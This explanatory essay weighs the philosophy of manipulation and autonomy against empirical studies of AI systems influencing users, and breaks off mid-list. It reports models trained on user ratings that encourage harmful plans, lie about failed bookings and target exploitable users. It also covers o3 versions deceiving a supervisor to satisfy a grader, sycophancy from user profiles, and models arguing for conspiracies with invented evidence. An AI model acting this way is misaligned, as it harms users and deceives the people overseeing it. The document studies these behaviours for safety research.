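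The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers to whether a program without intentions can manipulate people. One is that manipulation never required intent. Another is that it does, so the program only does something similar to manipulation. A third is to adopt the philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation as influence exerted without concern for how it works, and to look for that lack of concern in the program or its designers.

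Manipulation may not require intent, even when people do it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. Intent matters a good deal in deciding whom to blame, but it matters less in understanding what happened to Alice, because the notification has the same effect on her whether or not anything planned it.

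The ethicist Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can name the feature of an influence that bothers them and ask whether it is a problem. This seems the best approach to assessing AI systems. A claim that an assistant manipulates its users could mean that it hides something, frightens them needlessly, wears them down or leaves them worse off, and each requires different evidence. Some trials of AI persuasion already assess harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome.

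### When a goal is a person's own

A common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines *autonomy*, or self-government, but manipulation can also support a choice that someone has made for herself. In one of Noggle's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. It would still have been better to find another way. The same applies to an assistant that frightened Alice back onto her own diet. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation doesn't usually undermine autonomy, because the target still makes the choice.

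Whether she is right depends on what it takes for a choice, or the goal behind it, to be one's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Alice wants a burger, but she may also want not to act on that desire. On Frankfurt's view, she governs herself when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. A drug addict who acts on a craving he would rather resist is therefore not governing himself, while an addict who has no objection to his craving is governing himself, even if he couldn't stop.

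The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls accounts of this sort coherentist and notes that they make the origin of the higher-order desires irrelevant. This raises the question of what makes those desires Alice's own. If a further desire made them hers, that desire would need backing too, and so on without end. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered that a person can simply be satisfied with what moves them, meaning they feel no "restlessness or resistance" about it.

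That stops the regress, but it is a poor safeguard against an assistant that developers have trained to maximise satisfaction. The Alice who ends up content with her unhealthy routine feels no restlessness because the assistant has soothed it away, and the converted Bob is delighted with his beliefs. Both would pass Frankfurt's test, and the better the assistant is at satisfying its users, the more easily they would pass.

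John Christman (1991) also looks at the history of a desire. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her ability to reflect must not have been suppressed.

Suppose someone shows Alice a transcript of a year of the assistant's soothing messages and asks whether she would have resisted. Alice now likes her routine and may see nothing to object to. Christman's condition about suppressed reflection is meant to identify such cases, but the assistant may have left her ability to reflect intact and changed only what she reflects with, such as which risks come to mind. Asking Alice as she was before the messages would detect this influence, but that test is too strict in other cases. A boy might have resisted if he had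 noticed that his grandmother was teaching him to love poetry, yet at forty his love of poetry may still be his own.

Alfred Mele (1995) uses a story about two philosophers to argue that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she acquired them. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value hard work. Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean, who wants more publications, has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up, thinks about her life and wholeheartedly endorses it. The two now have the same values and the same attitudes towards them, so any test based only on the present must give the same result for both. Most people feel that only Ann's values are her own. Mele's explanation is that Beth acquired hers through a process that bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

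Beth's case is clear because she is brainwashed all at once and takes no part in it. An assistant works through conversation. Alice may consider and accept each of a thousand soothing remarks, so that nothing ever bypasses her reasoning, and still end up as far from where she began as Beth did. If Renzo is right that manipulators use people's reasoning, a rule against bypassing it will miss many of the cases that matter most for AI.

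Another group of philosophers asks whether a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. On this view, converted Bob is still in charge of himself if he would give up the conspiracy theory when he saw good evidence against it, but not if nothing could change his mind. The view is appealing partly because someone could check this by showing him the evidence. But someone also has to decide what counts as good evidence, and natural Bob and converted Bob would disagree about that.

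An assistant could also undermine Alice's autonomy without changing any of her goals. On some accounts, autonomy requires a person to trust and respect her own judgement. If the assistant kept correcting Alice until she felt unable to choose dinner without it, she would not meet this requirement, even if the assistant then recommended exactly what she had always liked.

None of these theories settles every case, but they show why an assistant can't establish that a change was acceptable by asking the person who changed. A satisfied answer is some evidence, but it is weak if the system has learned to produce satisfied answers.

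### The value change problem

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann builds an argument about AI on the idea that the route to a new value matters. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, it has three premises:

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes in what people value are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become more capable of it.

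Ammann concludes that making AI safe involves two duties. Systems must not cause illegitimate changes of value, and they must not block legitimate ones.

Some readers of the sequence reject the first premise. They think a person's deepest values don't change, or at least that nobody should want them to, and that what people call a change of values is only a new opinion about how to serve those values. But they accept that real people don't clearly separate their deep values from their derived ones. An assistant that sees only what Alice says and orders could hardly separate hers.

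Ammann supports the second premise with three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something his friend hears in jazz, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley knows nothing about jazz but soon becomes obsessed when a recommender system suggests one jazz video after another. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must be in how she acquired it.

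Her criterion is self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they remain to slow, stop or reverse it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley falls somewhere in between. Finley never set out to like jazz and watched videos that a company's system selected for the company's purposes, but was under far less pressure than Elsa. Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point and says that cases such as parenting and education still need work.

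The duty not to block legitimate change needs its own justification, because an assistant that leaves someone as they were may not seem to have wronged them. Ammann argues that a society that kept people from pursuing new values would take away an important freedom. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, and so should leave themselves room to find out that they are wrong again.

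A change can be blocked without anyone resisting it. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. When people write down what they care about as a score or a list of criteria, they start to overlook whatever it leaves out, so they have fewer chances to discover that it is incomplete. A recruiter who reads applications may come across an odd one and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong sort of person. Software that ranks the same applications by the firm's existing criteria will put the odd one at the bottom, and the firm will never learn from it. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit George's recorded tastes could likewise keep him from discovering what else he might come to enjoy.

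People who deliberately bind their future selves pose a further problem for the criterion. Alice did this when she told the assistant to refuse any later requests for fast food. She directed the process as fully as anyone could, but she used that control to remove her own ability to change course, so the two halves of Ammann's criterion conflict. Diana faces a milder version of the problem. If she can switch off the exercise nudges whenever she likes, she will do it when she is tired, which is when she needs them.

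Readers of the sequence also raised a thought experiment in which someone is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them 1% more like a murderer. They can refuse the next pill, but each one they take makes them slightly more willing to take another. Every step is voluntary and they could stop at any point, yet the result is terrible. Signing a contract against further pills would prevent this, but it would also let an earlier self overrule a later one. The ability to change course therefore protects people only as long as the changes they undergo leave them wanting to use it.

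### Preferences about one's own preferences

Asking people beforehand is one way to find out which changes they would welcome. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference to ask about. *Meta-preferences* are about what one's preferences are or will be, and *preference-change preferences* are about how they form. For example, Alice might want to enjoy vegetables more and be happy for a cooking class to change her tastes, but refuse to have them changed by subliminal messages.

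Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence unless it knows its users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Alice may like burgers and wish she didn't, while someone else orders just as many and is content to like them. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that preserved his current tastes would serve him badly. Ashton and Franklin also think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger bar can change what Alice wants for dinner without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change that wish too.

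One proposal is that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone could ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what is coming. Such a warning would be of little use unless the predictions were good, and the models in the PUPPET experiment fell well short of that.

As Ashton and Franklin themselves point out, better prediction would create a different problem. A system that may change only what users agree to change could influence what they agree to. If it first persuaded Alice that worrying about food is neurotic, she would then consent to everything that followed. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be. If meta-preferences really are more stable, changing them should be harder than changing what someone wants for dinner, but a system that talks to a person every day for years has plenty of time to do it.

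Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional and spontaneous, and they might object to an assistant that always sided with their cooler reflections.

### Advice for the person one hopes to become

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers an assistant that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are now and one of their *aspirational self*, the person they would like to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between the two. If someone who wants to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has offered, the assistant compares the models and suggests whatever is most likely to bring the user closer to the person they hope to become.

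Aspirations are often vague, romantic or contradictory, and they change. Lang calls this difficulty the *Anchoring Problem*. The assistant can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, which may stop them from growing, or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever they say today, in which case it will go along with every passing excuse.

Suppose the assistant reminds Alice of her diet and she replies that it doesn't matter to her. Lang sees three possible explanations. The assistant's model of her may have been wrong from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them but deny it because living up to them is hard. If she is honest and knows herself well, the first two are easy to tell apart, because she will say either that she *never* cared about the diet or that she *no longer* does. But she could also say either of these things if she were making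 excuses.

Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Someone with one free day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can easily value both. The aspiring vegetarian's conflict is deeper. From the point of view she endorses, the pleasure of eating meat isn't a consideration, yet she still feels it and sometimes acts on it. Lang suggests that an assistant should support the endorsed point of view by default, while staying open to the possibility that the other one is the beginning of something better. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so, and an assistant that faithfully supported Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

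Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the assistant and the user discuss whether the user has really changed. The assistant might ask what Alice was thinking when she decided to drop the diet, and whether she has ever found something this hard before and kept going. The assistant asks for more explanation the more sudden, important and unexplained the change is. If the discussion doesn't settle the matter, the assistant leaves its model of her unchanged for the time being.

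This is much better than either fixed rule, and a good friend might do something similar. But it has a drawback that Lang underrates. The assistant doesn't forbid anything, but it keeps its old picture of Alice until she has made her case, so a person who changes for reasons she can't put into words will keep getting advice meant for who she used to be. Articulate people will find it easier to update their assistants, and they will also be better at making excuses sound like reasons. Lang counts guilt as evidence, though not proof, that someone is giving in to weakness, but Huck felt guilty about helping Jim escape, which was the right thing to do.

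### If all advice shapes people

The assistant's questions and comments would affect Alice. If it asked her every Friday whether she was sure about the burger, she might begin to doubt her choice. If it told her that deep down she valued her health, she might come to believe it and act accordingly. Lang calls this the *Interference Problem*.

A sceptic could object that if no influence is neutral and no one's goals are wholly their own, it seems arbitrary to complain when an AI system influences people too. Every list puts something first. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention the 90% who survive, the 10% who die, or both in some order, and patients seem more willing to agree when they hear about the survivors. Friends, parents and advertisers shape people all the time, and nobody chose their first values.

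Part of the answer is that autonomy doesn't require people to create their values from nothing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, that requirement would imply that nobody is autonomous. Autonomy requires the ability to assess one's desires and values critically, and influences differ greatly in how they affect that ability. Telling Alice about the salt gives her information she can assess, but wearing down her confidence in her own judgement makes her worse at assessing anything.

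Lang similarly replies that the real question is how an assistant should influence people, since an adviser who had no effect on anyone would be useless. An assistant could by default stick to plain text and factual claims, worded to bias people as little as possible, and do more only for users who ask for it. He also points out that people would have consented to this influence and could oversee it, unlike much of the advertising they already see. But he admits that it is hard to tell people in advance how an assistant that adapts to them will behave, which weakens this reassurance.

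The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument from unavoidable influence with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car, where he can't avoid bumping into people. He bumps a rival for the same job out of the car just as the door closes. Jones had to bump into some people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

Jones acted on purpose, while a recommender trained on clicks may have no purposes. Even so, its effects on Alice aren't accidental, because training has kept a particular arrangement of her menu for its effect on people like her, even if nobody decided to influence her.

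## Whether trained systems act on these incentives

The simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study acted on its incentive to polarise users, but it was trained from scratch. Developers usually train chat assistants to be careful and honest before anyone rewards them for pleasing users, and this earlier training might keep an assistant from ever trying the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

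### Training an assistant on its users' ratings

The first direct test with language models was *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Williams, Carroll and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new version. They built four situations:

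- Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gives high ratings to an assistant that supports it.
- Booking: the assistant's booking tool always fails. The user can't see this and gives low ratings to an assistant that reports the error.
- Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Users who go ahead have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
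- Politics: a user asks a loaded political question and gives high ratings for agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four within a few rounds of training. The model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medicine from her pharmacy was only borrowing against her future winnings. It claimed failed bookings had gone through, and it left out the drawbacks of gambling when users asked whether to start. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the first model.

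### Singling out the users who can be won over

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward an assistant for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable. They gave the model notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

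A short calculation shows why telling users apart matters so much. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by *g* with an exploitable user and lowers it by *l* with anyone else, and that a share *p* of users is exploitable. A model that treats everyone alike gains from the harmful reply only if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*

When *p* is 0.02, a system that can't tell which users are exploitable gains only if *g* is more than 49 times *l*. A system that can recognise them gains from exploiting them however few there are, so a user model can make an incentive worth acting on when it otherwise wouldn't be.

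The user model can be very crude. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in hinting that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, and the model had to tell them apart from what they said later. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

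The researchers tried two main remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

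The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples. This helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though it was told that the user couldn't see the tool's errors.

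### What simulated users leave unproved

The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a safety-trained model to act on this kind of incentive. It doesn't show how often real ratings create one, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They call the advice scenario unrealistic, since risky choices in it reliably lead to a good time. No real people took part, so nobody's beliefs or habits changed. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough to create the incentive, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to convince human evaluators of wrong answers.

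Existing human ratings give some idea of what users reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap grew to 23 percentage points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or other people, which is where an assistant ought to disagree. In Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often on such claims.

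Real people therefore sometimes reward the wrong kind of agreement, but far less consistently than the simulated users did. Who gives the ratings and what they think they are judging also seem to matter.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

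The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

User approval affected both the update's training and the decision to release it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

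This is the best public evidence that rewarding user approval can change a deployed assistant's behaviour for the worse, but it rests on OpenAI's own explanation. The company changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with the same update minus the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon regret, but Carroll and colleagues' formal results show that a longer horizon can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile.

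### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model a more general habit of finding out what gets a high score and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this by checking whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

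They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model acts only on what its developers want, and the second should if the model acts only to raise its score.

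In the early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. In the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made the second copy more honest by convincing it that honesty scores well.

The researchers also set the grader's preferences against users' preferences on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the shift toward the grader was much clearer on some tasks than on others.

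None of this shows a model trying to change its users. "Users" in the documents meant programmers in general, and the model had no opportunity to alter their preferences. If the grader is a program that checks code, a model that seeks its approval has no reason to influence users. The result matters for users mainly when their own ratings are part of the score. A model with this habit could then aim for a good rating from Alice, even if it knew that the developers wanted her to be healthy. This is an inference from the experiment, which didn't involve user ratings. The broken promises do show that a late version of the model would deceive a person to get its task done.

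### Whether a user model changes the answers

Training aside, an assistant may behave differently simply because it has information about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short sets of notes about invented users, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the notes contained a belief or trait that shouldn't have affected the answer, and the model failed if it deferred to that belief or trait. Another 200 cases tested for *leakage*, where irrelevant notes from one part of a person's life affect an answer about another. A further 100 tested whether the model used notes that would help.

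| Model | Sycophancy | Leakage | Failure to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 17.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These figures are far higher than anyone should expect in everyday use. The researchers ran an automated search for cases that made models fail, then kept those that also made models outside the search fail. For sycophancy and leakage, they also gave each model three tries per case and counted a failure if any try failed. If the tries are independent, a 59% failure rate over three tries means a single try fails between 26% and 59% of the time, depending on how much the cases differ in difficulty. For the median model, the range is 72% to 97.8%.

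Removing the notes substantially reduced sycophancy. When the researchers passed on only notes whose wording closely matched the question, the strictest setting reduced average sycophancy from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful notes from 20% to 97%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a better idea of the typical size of the effect. They asked 14 models the same 3,298 questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Giving the models somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on what the profile said about the user. These users were invented too, and the researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement.

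For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students put their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, both with a memory profile drawn from those conversations and with no context. The profile increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency to take the user's side by 45%, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33% and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 16%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

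The students also judged how much political explanations from two of the models reflected their own views. Giving a model a student's conversations as context made its explanations reflect the student's views more, but only when the model could accurately infer those views. This suggests that what a model infers about its user can affect how it describes the world to them. Stronger models have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the near-zero results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the problem is avoidable.

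### Agreement or steering

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that assistants steer anyone. An assistant that tells Alice her burgers are fine may simply be agreeing with what she already thinks, whereas a system that steers tries to change her in a way that will raise its score. An observer who sees only a pleasant reply can't tell which is happening.

A model can agree with users for several reasons that don't involve an incentive to change them. It may imitate agreeable writing, or treat a user's profile as a hint about what kind of answer to give. It can also learn to agree from training meant to teach something else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for a warm style raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when users stated a belief in their question.

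Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect when an AI judge supplied the reward. They asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such sets of rules agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often, on average, than when trained on rules for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results.

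Agreeing with users is also the simpler explanation for most of what happened with GPT-4o, for the studies of stored notes, and for the therapy and politics conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't explain the other two situations in that experiment. In the advice conversations, users hadn't made up their minds, and the assistant's later ratings depended on what they did next. The assistant learned to make the risky choice more likely. In the booking conversations, users wanted to book and the filtered assistant talked them out of it. The same training method therefore produced either agreement or steering, depending on which was rewarded.

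The model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it intended to manipulate anyone, because that reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its answers. In one case, the reasoning included a plan to validate a man's belief that he needed methamphetamine for his job, so that he would keep coming back to therapy. More often, it described the model's harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

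Current evidence suggests more strongly that the assistants people use are agreeing with users than that they are shaping them. A stricter test would look for replies that users dislike now but that make them easier to please later, since a system that only agrees wouldn't give such replies. Training that optimises only one or two replies ahead will seldom reward this strategy. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They think better training methods would make long-term manipulation more effective.

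### Feeds that change opinions

Recommender systems have optimised for user behaviour for much longer than chat assistants have. Sceptics can similarly argue that a feed trained on clicks only shows people what they already like. Field experiments can show whether changing a feed changes the people who read it, though they don't reveal what happened in training.

Earlier experiments in collaboration with Meta suggested that feed algorithms don't shape users' political views. The researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. But as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, those studies couldn't determine whether the algorithm had shaped people's views before the experiments began.

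*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active American users of X. The researchers moved some people from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one and others the opposite way. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect.

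This asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This could help explain Meta's results, since turning off an algorithm doesn't undo the choices people made while it was on. The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days to show them either more or fewer hostile partisan posts. This changed users' feelings towards the opposing party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

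*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. For six months, a browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts according to one of five methods, for example by promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. For comparison, that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The wider index of polarisation, one of ten main outcomes, fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, and most of the other outcomes didn't change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people may have seen the usual feeds on their phones.

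Together these experiments are good evidence that feeds influence their readers. They are much weaker evidence that a recommender has learned to change people because doing so raises its score. Stray and colleagues chose their rankings to improve people's attitudes, and X's algorithm may promote conservative posts only because they attract clicks. Testing whether the algorithm exploits user tampering, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, would probably require X's training system and data, and a way to simulate users whose preferences never change.

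The experiments bear on Russell's suggestion that extreme users are more profitable because they are more predictable. If polarising people were the main way to hold their attention, rankings that reduced polarisation should have lowered the time users spent on every platform. In Stray and colleagues' study, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

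## Effects on what users believe

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but an assistant can argue with its user, answer objections and make up evidence. Researchers have run several large trials to measure how much this changes people's beliefs. In nearly all of them, the researchers told the model what to argue for, so these trials, like the PUPPET experiment, show what a model can do when instructed but not what training would lead it to do.

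### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

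In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour.

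In the first experiment, the truth more often produced large changes in belief, an advantage that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants nevertheless thought the model promoting the conspiracy gave them more new information and better arguments. They had picked theories they found half-plausible, so this model encouraged a suspicion they already had, while the other challenged it. A developer who trained on ratings like these would reward the model that misled people.

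The third experiment told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the fourth tried four newer models with permission to invent evidence. These are the results for models told to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
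| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

Instructing the model to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and left its ability to argue against conspiracies roughly intact. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't make the case for the theory, and it often argued against it while setting out the facts. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it.

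Accuracy is only a partial safeguard. Even when GPT-4o was meant to be accurate, it raised belief a little by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. A fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line might find nothing to correct.

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants what had happened and had a second model rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about chemtrails dropped to 10%. The new beliefs were therefore easy to correct within minutes when the source admitted the deception. If an assistant misled Alice about her diet, she would probably get no such admission. The researchers also could not ethically leave people misinformed, so the experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

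A model that argued for a conspiracy changed what people believed much more than what they were willing to say in public, while a model that argued against one changed both. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the conspiracy, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the conspiracy, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance.

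Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. The estimated gap in belief between hearing one side and hearing the other was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter. A system with data on these traits could identify the people who are easiest to persuade, even if it couldn't predict which argument would work best on each of them.

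### Beliefs that lead to commitments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to put up money as well as report their beliefs on a slider, because people may report a belief they aren't prepared to act on. The Google DeepMind project ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly promoting one side. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while another was given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results measure the effect of the conversation beyond that of reading one-sided material.

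With two versions of the model, the researchers could separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done to someone by undermining their reasoning, whether or not it works. The researchers estimated it by counting the model's replies that contained any of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. *Outcome harm* is a change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person. They estimated this by checking whether people moved towards the model's side, which is a loose measure because an honest argument can also move people, and the change may not harm them.

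The results varied by subject:

- Investments: both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and made people more likely to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had settled on.
- Policies: both versions changed more minds and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations.
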